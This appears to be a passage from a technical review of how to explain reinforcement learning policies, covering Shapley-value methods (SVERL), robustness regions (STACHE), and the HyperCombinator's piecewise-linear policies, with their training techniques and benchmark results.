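*XRL-Bench* (2024) offers a common framework for scoring the fidelity and stability of explanations of agents with tabular or image inputs. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers measure fidelity with several tests that aren't equivalent, and that complete methods automatically pass one of these tests, which checks whether the attributions add up to the change in output. In the pole example, attributing 1.3 to ω and nothing to θ would pass that test.

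A stricter test is whether an explanation predicts what the policy will do next. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, ran such a test on three policies trained for different goals in Crafter, an open-world survival game. A language model wrote explanations based on SHAP and other tools. A second model derived five predictions from each explanation, of the form "if the state changed in this way, the agent would do that", and the experimenters ran the policy to check them. Over 41 scenarios, 20% of the predictions were correct with the best existing approach. Accuracy rose to 46% when the first model had to test its claims on edited states before finalising the explanation, but was 18% when it was only asked to reflect on its draft.

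These scores rate whole explanations, not SHAP alone, and each explanation is tested on different predictions. Still, the improvement came from running the policy on changed states, as Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend.

Maier and colleagues think the underlying problem is that deep networks offer no known answer to check an attribution against, so it "can be plausible, confident, and wrong with no way to tell". As a test case, they rebuilt the Atari console as a program that supports gradients, reproduced all 64 supported games exactly, and showed that gradient methods can run on it. Every step of the console is known, so researchers could check an attribution against the real mechanism. They haven't yet used it to rank attribution methods, and it would test explanations of the console rather than of an agent.

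An attribution of one action to one feature can be checked against a correct answer, because a ReLU policy's response to any change in its input is computable. Pessimism about attribution methods is therefore excessive for this narrow question. There is still no agreed way to credit several features for a joint effect, or to decide which human concept a group of units represents.

### Shapley values for reinforcement learning

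All these methods explain a network's output, not the return the agent earns. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) extend their 2023 paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, into a framework called SVERL. SVERL computes separate Shapley values for a feature's influence on the action, the return, and a prediction of the return.

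SVERL hides a feature by averaging over the states that the policy visits and that match the known features, C. When SVERL explains an action, v(C) is the policy's average behaviour in those states. When it explains the return, v(C) is the expected return if the agent acts on this partial information whenever it is in the state under study and follows its normal policy everywhere else. When it explains a prediction, v(C) is the average predicted return over the matching states.

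Their main example is a self-driving car that reads road signs. At the first junction the sign points right and shows 10 miles. At the second it points left and shows 2 miles. Each move costs 1 and reaching the goal earns 10. Either turn at the first junction leads to the goal in the same number of moves, but a wrong turn at the second ends the trip. In every case, direction and distance turn out to have equal Shapley values:

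| What the value explains | Each feature, first junction | Each feature, second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn taken | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Return | 0 | 2.5 |
| Predicted return | −0.25 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign determines the turn, but the turn doesn't affect the return. At the second, a car that couldn't read the sign would turn the wrong way half the time, cutting its expected return from 9 to 4. The two features share this loss of 5. The last row reflects only that the sign reveals how far away the goal is.

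Separating these three quantities is useful because people easily confuse them. For instance, a Shapley analysis of the critic explains the critic's prediction, not the agent's action.

The equal credit for distance is more questionable, because the car follows the arrows and ignores the distances. Distance gets credit because it reveals which junction the car has reached, and therefore which way the arrow points. Beechey and colleagues discuss the alternative of filling in hidden features without regard to the known ones. This gives zero credit to any feature the policy doesn't use, but it may run the policy on impossible states, such as a right arrow with 2 miles. They prefer the first approach, partly because neural networks tend to use every feature at least a little.

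The choice matters a great deal for robots. In the earlier example, two sensors measure the same angle and have coefficients of 20 and 0. If the angle is 0.1, the average angle is zero and velocity is ignored, SVERL's preferred approach gives each sensor 1, as it would if the coefficients were 35 and −15. The alternative gives 2 and 0 in the first case, and 3.5 and −1.5 in the second. The preferred approach therefore measures how informative each sensor is about the action, while the alternative measures what the policy computes from it. The alternative better reflects how much an input influenced an action, even though it relies on impossible states.

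Computing time is the other obstacle, because exact Shapley values require going through every set of features and every state. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train one network to predict the policy's behaviour from partial information and a second to output the Shapley values directly. In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, where exact values are available, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. With up to 36 features and at least 280 billion states, training still settled after roughly a million updates per network. But nobody can compute the exact values at that size, and the second network learns to explain the first network's approximation, including its errors. In the small game, a variant that replaces the first network with random samples was more accurate and halved the training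 time.

For robots with continuous states and actions, the framework is still mostly theoretical. Beechey and colleagues define the Shapley values of a motor's average command but give no example, because that would require estimating how often the policy visits each region of a continuous space. Beechey and Şimşek also call this estimation a key challenge. A feature's influence on the return may also be uninformative in such tasks. A running robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, so hiding a feature in one state would change one action in a thousand, and the return would usually change very little.

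### The region in which the action stays the same

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) explains a decision in terms of nearby states instead of giving each feature a number. It returns the robustness region, which is the connected set of states around the current one where the action stays the same, and the minimal counterfactuals, which are the smallest changes to the state that would alter the action.

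The search starts at the current state and checks the policy's action in every state one step away, where a step changes a number by one or swaps one category for another. It adds states with the same action to the region and continues from them. States with a different action mark the region's edge. The method needs no gradients or weights, and its result is exact because it runs the policy itself.

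Elashkin and Grumberg tested the method on a small taxi game. When the taxi was at the passenger's location, a fully trained policy chose to pick the passenger up, and the region contained 3 states that differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger one step changed the action, as it should. In another state, where the taxi had to drive south, the region contained 125 states. A half-trained policy drove the wrong way in that same state, and its region contained only one state.

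One grid-world study calls a decision to move forward brittle because its region contained only 2 states. The pickup region was nearly as small, but the study treats its size as a sign of precision. An engineer therefore can't tell from a region's size whether a decision is sound. Someone still has to examine the counterfactuals and know which changes should matter.

STACHE works only where states and actions are discrete. With 17 features at ten values each, a grid would have 10¹⁷ states, although the search visits only the region and its edge. A torque also changes slightly with almost any change of state, so "the same action" would have to mean an action within some tolerance. If that tolerance is small, a ReLU policy's local coefficients show how far the state can change before the action exceeds it, without a search. In the pole policy at θ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, the coefficients (8, 1)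 hold for every state within 0.07. The force therefore stays within 0.1 of its current value for any change of state smaller than 0.1/√(8² + 1²), or about 0.012. Changing the lean is the quickest way to exceed that limit.

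## How does a policy made of a few linear pieces work?

A compact piecewise-linear policy consists of a short list of linear sub-policies and a gate that picks one of them for the current state. The chosen sub-policy's coefficients explain the action just as a linear policy's do. The gate may pick a different sub-policy in another state, but always from the same list.

### Mixtures of linear experts

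This design is older than deep reinforcement learning. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) divided a vowel-recognition task among several very simple networks, called experts, and trained a gating network to allocate cases among them. They wanted to avoid interference, where training a single network on one subtask disturbs what it has learned about another.

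Earlier systems had blended the experts' outputs. Suppose the correct output is 1, two experts produce 0.4 and 1.6, and the gate weights them equally. The blend is exactly right, so training leaves both experts alone, although neither is close to the answer by itself. Anyone who studied one expert's coefficients would learn little about the system's output. Jacobs and colleagues therefore compared two ways of measuring the error:

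blended error = (d − Σ pᵢoᵢ)²

competitive error = Σ pᵢ(d − oᵢ)²

Here d is the correct output, oᵢ is the output of expert i, and pᵢ is the weight the gate gives that expert. In the example, the blended error is 0 and the competitive error is 0.36. The competitive error shrinks only when individual experts improve or the gate shifts weight to the better ones. The paper's experiments used a variant of the competitive error that worked better in practice.

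Each expert in the vowel task could draw only one straight line between classes. Mixtures of four or eight experts classified 90% of the test cases correctly, the same as ordinary networks, and needed about half as many passes through the training data. But in every run, all but two or three experts ended up with almost no weight.

*Regularizing Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (Akrour, Veiga and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to simulated robots. Its gate is a neural network that outputs a probability for each sub-policy. At each step, the policy samples one sub-policy from these probabilities, and that sub-policy computes the action as a linear function of the state plus noise. The training algorithm, PPO, treats the choice of sub-policy as part of the action, so it learns the gate and the sub-policies together. Fewer than ten linear sub-policies were typically enough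 to compete with a dense network.

Wabartha and Pineau call this a soft partition and contrast it with their own policy, which uses a single sub-policy at every step. The contrast is somewhat overstated, since Akrour and colleagues never average the sub-policies' actions either. Their partition is soft because the same state can lead to different sub-policies on different visits, and it becomes less soft as training reduces the randomness. The later policy in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (Akrour, Tateo and Peters, 2020) does blend actions. It averages a few fixed actions, weighted by how close the current state is to each of a few example states.

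### From state to action

Wabartha and Pineau call their policy the HyperCombinator. They mostly test versions with 8 and 64 sub-policies, HC8 and HC64. In the control tasks, it computes an action in five steps:

1. The gate, a dense network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, takes the state and outputs one score per sub-policy.
2. The gate's last layer turns the scores into a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the highest score and a 0 for every other.
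3. Multiplying a matrix of stored coefficients by this vector picks out the coefficients of one sub-policy.
4. The policy multiplies those coefficients by the features and adds a constant.
5. A tanh function squashes the result into the permitted range.

In symbols, action = tanh(wₖ · x + b), where k is the sub-policy with the highest score.

Take the pole on its cart, with θ for the lean and ω for the angular velocity. Suppose the list holds two sub-policies, one for swinging the pole up and one for balancing it:

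| Sub-policy | Coefficient of θ | Coefficient of ω |
|---|---|---|
| Swing | 0 | 2 |
| Balance | 20 | 3 |

Suppose the constant is zero and, at θ = 0.1 and ω = −0.5, the gate's scores are 0.4 for swing and 1.9 for balance. Balance has the higher score, so the one-hot vector is (0, 1), which selects the coefficients (20, 3). The earlier linear pole policy had the same coefficients, so the lean again contributes 2 and the velocity −1.5. These sum to 0.5, and the action is tanh(0.5) ≈ 0.46.

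Xie and colleagues' time-varying policies also use a network to produce coefficients, but that network computes a new table for each moment, whereas the HyperCombinator's gate can only pick from a fixed list. A researcher sets the length of the list by choosing how many scores the gate outputs.

The gate is much larger than the list of linear sub-policies it selects from. For Cheetah run, with 17 features and 6 motors, HC8 stores 8 × 102 = 816 coefficients and 6 constants. Its gate has about 2.1 million weights and biases, roughly twice as many as the entire SAC policy Wabartha and Pineau compare it with. The gate also divides the state space in a complicated way, so one sub-policy can apply in many separate regions, and a policy with few linear functions may still have many regions.

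### Training a gate that makes hard choices

Gradient-based training adjusts each weight using the gradient, which measures how the action would change if that weight changed slightly. Step 2 makes the gradient zero almost everywhere for the gate's weights. If the balance score rises from 1.9 to 1.91, for example, the one-hot vector is still (0, 1) and the action is still 0.46. Training would therefore never adjust the gate.

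Wabartha and Pineau get around this with two techniques. The first, the Gumbel-Softmax, replaces the hard choice with a smooth one. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, define it as

yᵢ = exp((sᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((sⱼ + gⱼ)/τ),

where sᵢ is the score of option i (strictly, the logarithm of its probability, which differs from the score only by a constant that cancels), gᵢ is random noise, and τ is a setting called the temperature. The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, which has a convenient property. If you add it to each score and take the highest total, you pick each option exactly as often as its probability requires. In the example, swing would win 18% of the time and balance 82%.

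The temperature controls how strongly the weights y favor the winning option. Without noise, the weights for swing and balance are almost exactly 0 and 1 at a temperature of 0.1. They are 0.18 and 0.82 at a temperature of 1, and 0.45 and 0.55 at a temperature of 7. Low temperatures come closest to a hard choice, but they make the gradients erratic. The gradients almost vanish when one option is clearly ahead and become very large near a tie. High temperatures give steadier gradients but approximate the hard choice less closely.

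The second technique is the straight-through estimator. The policy uses the one-hot vector to compute the action, but backpropagation uses the gradient of the smooth weights instead. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) traces the idea to a 2012 lecture by Hinton.

In the example, suppose the critic's estimate of the return rises with the force. The balance sub-policy gives a sum of 0.5, while swing would have given 2 × (−0.5) = −1. The backward pass treats the policy as if it could shift weight smoothly from one to the other. At a temperature of 1, and ignoring the noise and the final tanh, raising the balance score changes the weights at a rate of 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.15 per unit. The force therefore appears to rise at a rate of 0.15 × 1.5 = 0.22, so the update raises the balance score and also lowers the swing score, even though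 the policy didn't use swing.

This gradient is biased. The critic's slope is measured at the applied force, 0.5, but the update uses it to judge a force of −1. If the estimated return increases as the force rises slightly above 0.5 but is higher still at −1, the update pushes the gate the wrong way. The 2013 paper notes that the straight-through gradient has the right sign for a single layer of units, but that this is not guaranteed with more layers. Training with this gradient often works anyway, and *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026), which uses the same combination to choose reactions in a simulation, reports effective training despite the possible bias.

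Hard choices seem to make training a little less effective than soft ones. When Jang and colleagues trained networks to complete the lower half of handwritten digits, the straight-through version had a loss of 59.7 and the fully smooth version 59.0 (lower is better). On a second task, generating digits, the losses were 107.8 and 101.5. But a smooth gate would blend the sub-policies during training, so no single set of coefficients from the list would describe what the agent did.

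The noise could also make the policy harder to interpret, but Wabartha and Pineau use it only when updating the actor. Whenever the agent acts, in training or evaluation, the gate picks the sub-policy with the highest score without noise, so the same state always leads to the same sub-policy until the next update. SAC still adds random variation to the action during training, but a separate dense network controls its size. Updating that variation therefore can't shift the mean action, as it can in their SAC policy.

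Wabartha and Pineau keep SAC's pair of dense critic networks unchanged, each with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, because the critic supplies a gradient with respect to the action whatever kind of actor produced it. For the same reason, the HyperCombinator can serve as the actor in other actor-critic algorithms that don't require a particular form of policy.

### Keeping all the sub-policies in use

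The gate can collapse and send every state to the same sub-policy, which makes the whole policy linear. A sub-policy that is slightly better early on is chosen more often, so it receives more training and gets further ahead. Jacobs and colleagues saw a milder case, in which some experts went unused.

To discourage this, Wabartha and Pineau reward the gate for spreading states across the list. They take the share mₖ of a training batch that goes to each sub-policy and add a bonus proportional to the entropy of those shares:

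H = −Σ mₖ log mₖ.

With eight sub-policies, H is 0 if one sub-policy handles every state and 2.08 if all eight handle equal shares. The bonus applies to the average over the batch, so it doesn't push the gate towards an even split between sub-policies in any single state, as an entropy bonus on each choice separately would.

The bonus has a weight of only 0.001 in the control tasks. In the maze tasks, where the gate was harder to train, Wabartha and Pineau raise it to 0.01, set the temperature to 7 instead of 1, and penalize large weights in the gate's last layer. With low temperatures, HC64 failed to solve even the simplest maze. These measures may affect what a reader later sees in the policy, because a gate pushed to use every sub-policy in the list may divide work between them when the task doesn't require it.

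Akrour and colleagues rely on randomness instead. They start the sub-policies at different points in the range of possible actions and make the gate choose among them at random some of the time, less often as training goes on.

### One constant for the whole list

All the HyperCombinator's sub-policies share the same constants, one per motor. This limits what each sub-policy can do, but it makes them easier to compare, because any difference between two sub-policies' actions must come from the features. In the pole example, the balance sub-policy outputs 0.5 and the swing sub-policy outputs −1, a difference of 1.5. The lean contributes (20 − 0) × 0.1 = 2 to this difference, and the velocity contributes (3 − 2) × (−0.5) = −0.5.

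Wabartha and Pineau describe the shared constant as a default that every sub-policy outputs when all features are zero. In some tasks, the features can't all be zero. Their cart-pole policy, for example, takes the sine and cosine of the pole's angle as inputs, and these can't both be zero. When the pole is upright, the cosine is 1, so each sub-policy's coefficient for the cosine works like a constant specific to that sub-policy.

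The sub-policies share only the constants and the gate. When training adjusts the action for a state where balance applies, the coefficients of swing don't change. This removes most of the entanglement found in dense policies. The rest is in the gate, since an update for one state can change which sub-policy applies in another.

### Six properties of an interpretable policy

Wabartha and Pineau list six properties that an interpretable piecewise-linear policy should ideally have, and claim that the HyperCombinator has four of them. They argue that dense policies lack the fourth and fifth. The other entries in the last column of this table follow from how ReLU networks work.

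| Property | Requirement | HyperCombinator | Dense ReLU policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-policy transparency | The calculation from features to action is easy to understand | Yes | One decision at a time |
| Assignation transparency | The choice of sub-policy is easy to understand | No | No |
| Separation | Each step uses a single sub-policy, in training and evaluation | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual reasoning | A reader can compare the chosen sub-policy with the others | Yes | No |
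| Generalisation | Sub-policies carry over to similar states | Yes | No |
| Causality | A reader can justify each feature's causal influence on success | No | No |

Separation is an advantage over policies that blend their sub-policies, but not over dense ReLU policies, which also apply exactly one linear function at each step.

The argument for generalisation is structural: with only eight functions for a thousand steps, the policy has to reuse them across many states. That seems right on average, although two nearly identical states on opposite sides of a gate boundary still get different coefficients. The list also supports counterfactual reasoning only about the action itself. It shows that swing would have pushed the cart with −1, but not whether the pole would then have fallen.

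The missing causality matters most when judging an input's influence. Wabartha and Pineau point out that a feature can help determine which sub-policy applies and still have a coefficient of zero in it. If the pole hangs almost straight down, with θ = 3.1 and ω = 1, the swing sub-policy gives a sum of 2, all of it from the velocity, because the lean's coefficient is zero. But the gate selected swing because of the lean. With the same velocity near the top, at θ = 0.1, it would have selected balance, which gives 20 × 0.1 + 3 × 1 = 5. The zero coefficient describes the swing sub-policy exactly but omits the lean's main effect on the policy.

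Dense ReLU policies have a version of this problem, but their actions change continuously with the state, whereas the HyperCombinator's can jump. If a gate boundary passed through θ = 0.1 and ω = −0.5, a tiny change in the lean could change the sum from 0.5 to −1, and neither set of coefficients would show this. Wabartha and Pineau report that these jumps didn't make their policies unstable in practice.

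### Reading the cart-pole policy

Wabartha and Pineau use a cart-pole, a running robot and a maze to illustrate what the HyperCombinator reveals. They interpreted the policies themselves and didn't test whether other people could do the same.

In the cart-pole task, HC8 has to swing the pole up from below and then balance it. Each sub-policy calculates the force using five coefficients, one each for the cart's position, the cart's velocity, the sine and cosine of the pole's angle, and the pole's angular velocity. Sub-policy 0, which does most of the balancing, has a negative coefficient for the cart's velocity. Wabartha and Pineau explain that a cart moving right makes the pole tilt left, so the policy pushes the cart left to bring it back under the pole.

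While balancing the pole, the policy sometimes alternates between sub-policies 0 and 1. Both have a large positive coefficient for a feature that Wabartha and Pineau call the cosine of the angle. They explain that this feature is near zero when the pole is balanced, and that the positive coefficient moves the cart to the right when the pole tilts right.

The cosine label is almost certainly wrong. A copy of the benchmark's code on Hugging Face lists the cosine before the sine, while Wabartha and Pineau list the sine first. In the code, the cosine is 1 when the pole is upright, so it can't distinguish a right tilt from a left tilt. The explanation makes sense if the feature is really the sine. The mistake is harmless here, but a reader who trusted the label would apply an exact coefficient to the wrong measurement.

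The explanation of the cart's velocity has a deeper problem. Treat the action as the cart's acceleration, and suppose a linear rule sets it to k₁ × position + k₂ × velocity + k₃θ + k₄ω. For small movements of a pole of length l under gravity g, the cart and pole settle only if every solution s of

ls⁴ + (k₄ − lk₂)s³ + (k₃ − g − lk₁)s² + gk₂s + gk₁ = 0

has a negative real part. That requires every coefficient in the equation to be positive, including gk₂, so the coefficient for the cart's velocity has to be positive. The same holds if the action is a force. To stop a cart that is drifting right, the controller first has to push it further right, so that the pole tips left, and then slow down while catching the pole.

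Sub-policy 0 has the opposite sign, so it can't keep the cart and pole steady indefinitely by itself. Either the drift is too slow to matter in a ten-second episode, or the other sub-policies correct it. In the second case, the policy balances the pole partly by switching between sub-policies, which someone reading them one at a time would miss. The coefficients are still exact, and without them we couldn't check the explanation.

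Sub-policies 2 and 6 are extremely similar, and the policy uses 6 only during a long stretch of 2, so a reader could probably treat them as one. Such duplicates are easy to spot in a list of eight sub-policies.

### Reading the runner and the maze

Wabartha and Pineau found the runner's stride in a chart of HC8's first 200 steps of Cheetah run. Within each cycle, the policy keeps one sub-policy for several steps before moving to the next. In a separate test, they replaced the policy's actions with random ones for 100 steps, and the cycle resumed afterwards.

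Wabartha and Pineau combine this chart with a heatmap of the coefficients for one motor. Sub-policies 2 and 3 have coefficients of the same sign for features 1 to 5 but of opposite sign for feature 0, so switching between them reverses the effect of feature 0 on that motor. The heatmap identifies features only by number, and they don't explain how the reversal affects the gait, so this interpretation is much less complete than the one for the cart-pole.

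In the maze, a four-legged robot has to walk down one corridor, across, and up another to reach a goal. Wabartha and Pineau put an HC8 actor with a smaller gate into RIS, a navigation algorithm that trains the policy using imagined intermediate goals. The resulting policy alternates between sub-policies 0 and 1 to walk straight and between 2 and 3 to turn. It begins by turning, and a video shows that the robot started out facing the wrong way.

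The pattern is less clear in other runs. In another HC8 example from the same maze, sub-policies 2 and 3 also carry the robot along the bottom corridor, so "turning" doesn't fully describe them. The pattern can also fade during training. After 500,000 training steps, one HC64 policy showed clear repeated sequences and took 410 steps to reach the goal. After two million training steps, it reached the goal in 252 steps, but the sequences were hard to make out. Wabartha and Pineau suggest that the policy may have overfitted the task, or that the pressure to use the whole list may have broken up the pattern. An HC16 policy solved a different maze without ever showing an obvious pattern.

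The architecture guarantees that a reader can look up the coefficients at every step, but not that the sequence of sub-policies will mean anything. People chose the names "walk straight" and "turn" after comparing the sequence with the robot's movement.

Later work on distillation produces similar lists. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (2025) starts with one linear sub-policy, splits regions where it performs badly, and merges neighbouring regions whose sub-policies have become similar. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) reduces a policy for a car in a valley to three linear functions. The car first climbs the left slope, then pushes right and uses its momentum to reach the top on the other side. This is the known solution to the task, so the interpretation is easy to check, but the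 task is a very favorable case because it has only two features and a familiar answer.

### The same questions for a dense policy

On Cheetah run, an engineer can put the same questions to HC8 and to the dense SAC policy:

| Question | Dense SAC policy | HC8 |
|---|---|---|
| Which coefficients produced this action? | Exact, after a backward pass | Exact, as part of the policy's output |
| How often do they recur? | About 950 different functions in 1,000 steps | At most 8 functions in any number of steps |
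| Can all of them be listed? | Not in practice | Yes, 816 coefficients and 6 constants |
| Why these coefficients and not others? | They depend on which of 2,048 units are on | They depend on a gate with about 2.1 million parameters |

For a single decision, the HyperCombinator has little advantage, since both policies give exact coefficients for the output before tanh. But a dense policy rarely uses the same function again, so the engineer has few other steps to compare with the stumble at step 400 in the earlier example. With HC8, the engineer can find every other step that used the same sub-policy and see whether the same coefficients caused trouble there. Changing one of these coefficients affects only the states where that sub-policy applies, although the robot may then move into states it wouldn't otherwise have reached.

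A short list of linear sub-policies can still be hard to understand. Akrour, Tateo and Peters doubt that linear policies are easy to interpret when the state has many features, unless most of the coefficients are zero. Nothing in the HyperCombinator's training pushes coefficients towards zero, so each of the runner's eight sub-policies is a full table of coefficients for 17 features and 6 motors. Wabartha and Pineau explain individual coefficients in physical terms for only one of the three tasks, the cart-pole, whose sub-policies have five coefficients each.

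## What does a small number of linear pieces cost in performance?

On a standard set of simulated control tasks, a HyperCombinator with eight linear sub-policies scores about 7% lower than a dense SAC policy, and one with 64 sub-policies scores about 2% lower. The loss is larger in mazes, and on some tasks it appears only after long training. Wabartha and Pineau ran nearly all the relevant experiments on their own method, so these results depend heavily on their experimental setup.

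### The control benchmark

Wabartha and Pineau compared HC8, HC64 and SAC on 23 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robots and simpler systems such as the cart-pole. They trained each policy for a million steps with each of ten random seeds. An episode earns at most 1,000 points, so dividing the return by 1,000 gives a score between 0 and 1 for any task.

To combine the scores, they use the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest.

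| Policy | Interquartile mean score | 95% confidence interval | Tasks where it scored at most 3% below SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC8 | 0.81 | 0.78 to 0.83 | 57% (13 of 23) |
| HC64 | 0.85 | 0.83 to 0.87 | 78% (18 of 23) |
| SAC | 0.87 | 0.86 to 0.88 | |

HC8 probably does perform worse than SAC, since its interval lies entirely below SAC's. HC64's interval overlaps with SAC's, and its performance loss may be close to zero, although both HyperCombinators scored below SAC on most tasks.

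The interquartile mean excludes the lowest quarter of runs, so a policy that failed completely affects the score no more than one that fell just below the cutoff. The loss also differed between tasks, with HC8 scoring more than 3% below SAC on ten of the 23. An engineer working on one robot would learn more from the most similar task than from the average. The HyperCombinators' returns varied more than SAC's, which Wabartha and Pineau attribute to the Gumbel-Softmax, so the engineer might have to train several policies and keep the best.

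Wabartha and Pineau chose the gate's size and the weight of the entropy bonus by trying combinations on Cheetah run, then used the same settings on every task. They ran SAC with the default settings of a public implementation. The overall scores are a reasonably fair test because 22 of the 23 tasks played no part in the tuning. But the comparison is biased toward the HyperCombinator on Cheetah run, which is the only task used in several of their other experiments.

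The benchmark also doesn't include a single linear policy trained in the same way, which would be a useful baseline. Earlier linear policies nearly matched dense networks on several simulated robots but fell far behind on HalfCheetah. Some of the 23 tasks may therefore need only one linear function, and the score of 0.81 doesn't show how much the other seven pieces contribute.

### Longer training

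A million training steps is not much for the hardest tasks in the suite. Wabartha and Pineau extended training to five million steps on Cheetah run and on three tasks in which a humanoid must stand, walk or run.

Both HyperCombinators led SAC on Cheetah run for roughly the first million steps, and then SAC overtook them. On Humanoid stand and Humanoid run, both led between about one and three million steps. Their lead was clearest on Humanoid stand, where they converged several million steps before SAC. Only HC64 led on Humanoid walk. By the end of training, SAC had matched or beaten both HyperCombinators.

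The main benchmark stops at a million steps, about when SAC overtakes the HyperCombinators on Cheetah run. The losses of 7% and 2% could therefore be larger with longer training. On the humanoid tasks, though, the HyperCombinators would have looked better at two million steps than at one million.

Wabartha and Pineau suggest that the early lead comes from reusing sub-policies. Updating one sub-policy changes the action in every state where it applies, so the policy learns more from each sample. This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. If it were right, HC8 should have gained at least as much as HC64, because it has to reuse its sub-policies more, yet on Humanoid walk HC8 gained nothing over SAC.

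The HyperCombinator's gate also has three hidden layers, while the SAC policy has two, and a separate network sets the size of the HyperCombinator's exploration noise. Testing a dense policy with both changes would have shown whether they alone speed up learning.

### From 4 to 256 sub-policies

The number of sub-policies is the setting that most directly trades readability for return. Wabartha and Pineau tested its effect by training seven versions on Walker walk for 2.5 million steps each, doubling the number from 4 up to 256.

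HC4 already averaged more than 900 points out of 1,000. The return tended to rise with the number of sub-policies up to 128, where it came close to SAC's, and fell at 256. Wabartha and Pineau suggest that having more sub-policies lets each one specialise in a smaller part of the state space, but makes it harder for the gate to learn how to chain them.

A shortage of training data for each sub-policy could also explain the fall. Each state in a training batch updates the coefficients of only the sub-policy that the gate selects for it. A batch holds 1,024 states, so if the gate spreads them evenly, each sub-policy learns from 256 states per update in HC4 but only four in HC256.

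On this task, the small gain in performance from extra sub-policies doesn't justify the added coefficients a reader has to interpret. Going from 4 to 128 sub-policies multiplies the number of coefficients by 32 and can add fewer than 100 points. But walking is a steady gait that needs little flexibility. The same sweep on a humanoid task, where the policies had more room to differ, would better show how many sub-policies a hard problem requires.

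### Recovering from random actions

On Cheetah run, a disturbance reduced the returns of HC8, HC64 and SAC by similar amounts, although a HyperCombinator might be expected to cope worse because its action can jump when the gate switches sub-policies. Wabartha and Pineau disturbed each policy with 100 steps of random actions, after which HC8's cycle resumed. They ran this test ten times for each of the ten seeds and compared each policy's return with that of an undisturbed episode.

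This is good evidence that the runner can recover from a large disturbance with only eight linear functions. It is weaker evidence that the jumps are harmless, because the gate has no effect during the random actions and the policy receives perfect measurements again afterwards. The jumps should matter most when the measurements are slightly wrong and the state is near a gate boundary, since the gate could then switch between two very different sub-policies from one step to the next. Adding a little noise to the features throughout an episode would test for that.

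### Mazes

The HyperCombinator's drop in performance is clearest in the mazes, where the reward gives the four-legged robot almost no guidance. Wabartha and Pineau trained the navigation algorithm RIS in four mazes, shaped like the letters U, S, Π and ω. They ran it with its usual dense policy and with HC8, HC16 and HC64, using ten seeds for each.

The dense policy and HC64 did well in all four mazes, though their results varied more in the Π and ω mazes. HC16 solved the U and S mazes most of the time, and HC8 solved only the U maze that often. All the HyperCombinators needed more training than the dense policy and failed more often overall.

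Individual runs show how slow and unstable the learning could be. After a million training steps, one HC64 policy in the ω maze still couldn't reach the goal within the 600-step limit. It took 481 steps after 1.5 million training steps and 354 after two million. An HC16 policy in the Π maze reached the goal in 319 steps after 1.5 million training steps, but failed again after two million.

Each variant reached the goal with at least one seed. Wabartha and Pineau conclude that a short list of linear functions can express a solution, but that the solution is hard to find. They attribute the difficulty to the mazes, which require navigation as well as control of the legs. A linear function of the robot's state can't plan a route around a wall, so the gate has to do most of the navigation, and the gate is the hardest part of the policy to train. The large gate from the control tasks failed in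 the mazes, and a much smaller one, with three layers of 64 units, worked best.

The comparison isn't perfectly even. Because of memory limits, Wabartha and Pineau trained the HyperCombinators on batches of 1,024 states, while the dense policy used 2,048. The dense policy did worse with the smaller batch, so some of the gap may come from the batch size. On the other hand, they tuned the HyperCombinator on two of the four mazes and left most of RIS's settings at their defaults.

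### Would a smaller dense network do instead?

The obvious way to use fewer linear functions is to shrink the dense network. Wabartha and Pineau trained SAC on Cheetah run with 24 actor sizes, from one hidden layer of 2 units to three layers of 256. They used ten seeds for each size, ran each policy for ten episodes, and counted the distinct linear functions it applied in each episode.

Networks that used more functions generally had higher returns. The larger networks averaged about 800 points. To reach 700, a network needed at least 200 functions per episode, applying each about five times on average. Networks that used fewer than 100 functions barely passed 600. HC8 scored higher than the largest of these networks while using at most eight functions.

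Wabartha and Pineau tuned the HyperCombinator on cheetah run, and longer training would have put the large dense networks ahead of HC8. Neither fact seems enough to explain the gap of about 200 points between HC8 and the dense networks with fewer than 100 functions.

A bigger reservation is that counting linear functions ignores the gate. On this task, a dense policy with one hidden layer of 32 units has 774 weights and biases. HC8's list of linear functions has 822 numbers, and its gate has about 2.1 million more. The small network uses more linear functions but has far fewer numbers to write down. HC8 is better for a reader who wants to see every function the policy can apply, but someone who wants to work through the whole calculation by hand might prefer the small network.

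Wabartha and Pineau also tried an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of the network's weights and pushes many of them to zero. They hoped sparser networks would use fewer linear functions.

| Dense network | Penalty weight | Return | Distinct functions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 1,024 units | 10⁻⁷ | 823 | 962 |
| Two layers of 1,024 units | 10⁻⁶ | 761 | 966 |
| Two layers of 1,024 units | 10⁻⁵ | 815 | 917 |
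| Two layers of 1,024 units | 10⁻⁴ | 0.8 | 1 |
| One layer of 4 units | 10⁻⁷ | 385 | 4.5 |
| One layer of 4 units | 10⁻⁶ | 417 | 5.6 |
| One layer of 4 units | 10⁻⁵ | 429 | 9.7 |
| One layer of 4 units | 10⁻⁴ | 391 | 4.4 |

The large networks kept their return, and more than 900 linear functions, until the penalty was strong enough to make them fail. The tiny networks used ten functions or fewer but got only about half the return. The penalty can explain little of that reduction, because a network with four units has at most 16 activation patterns even without it.

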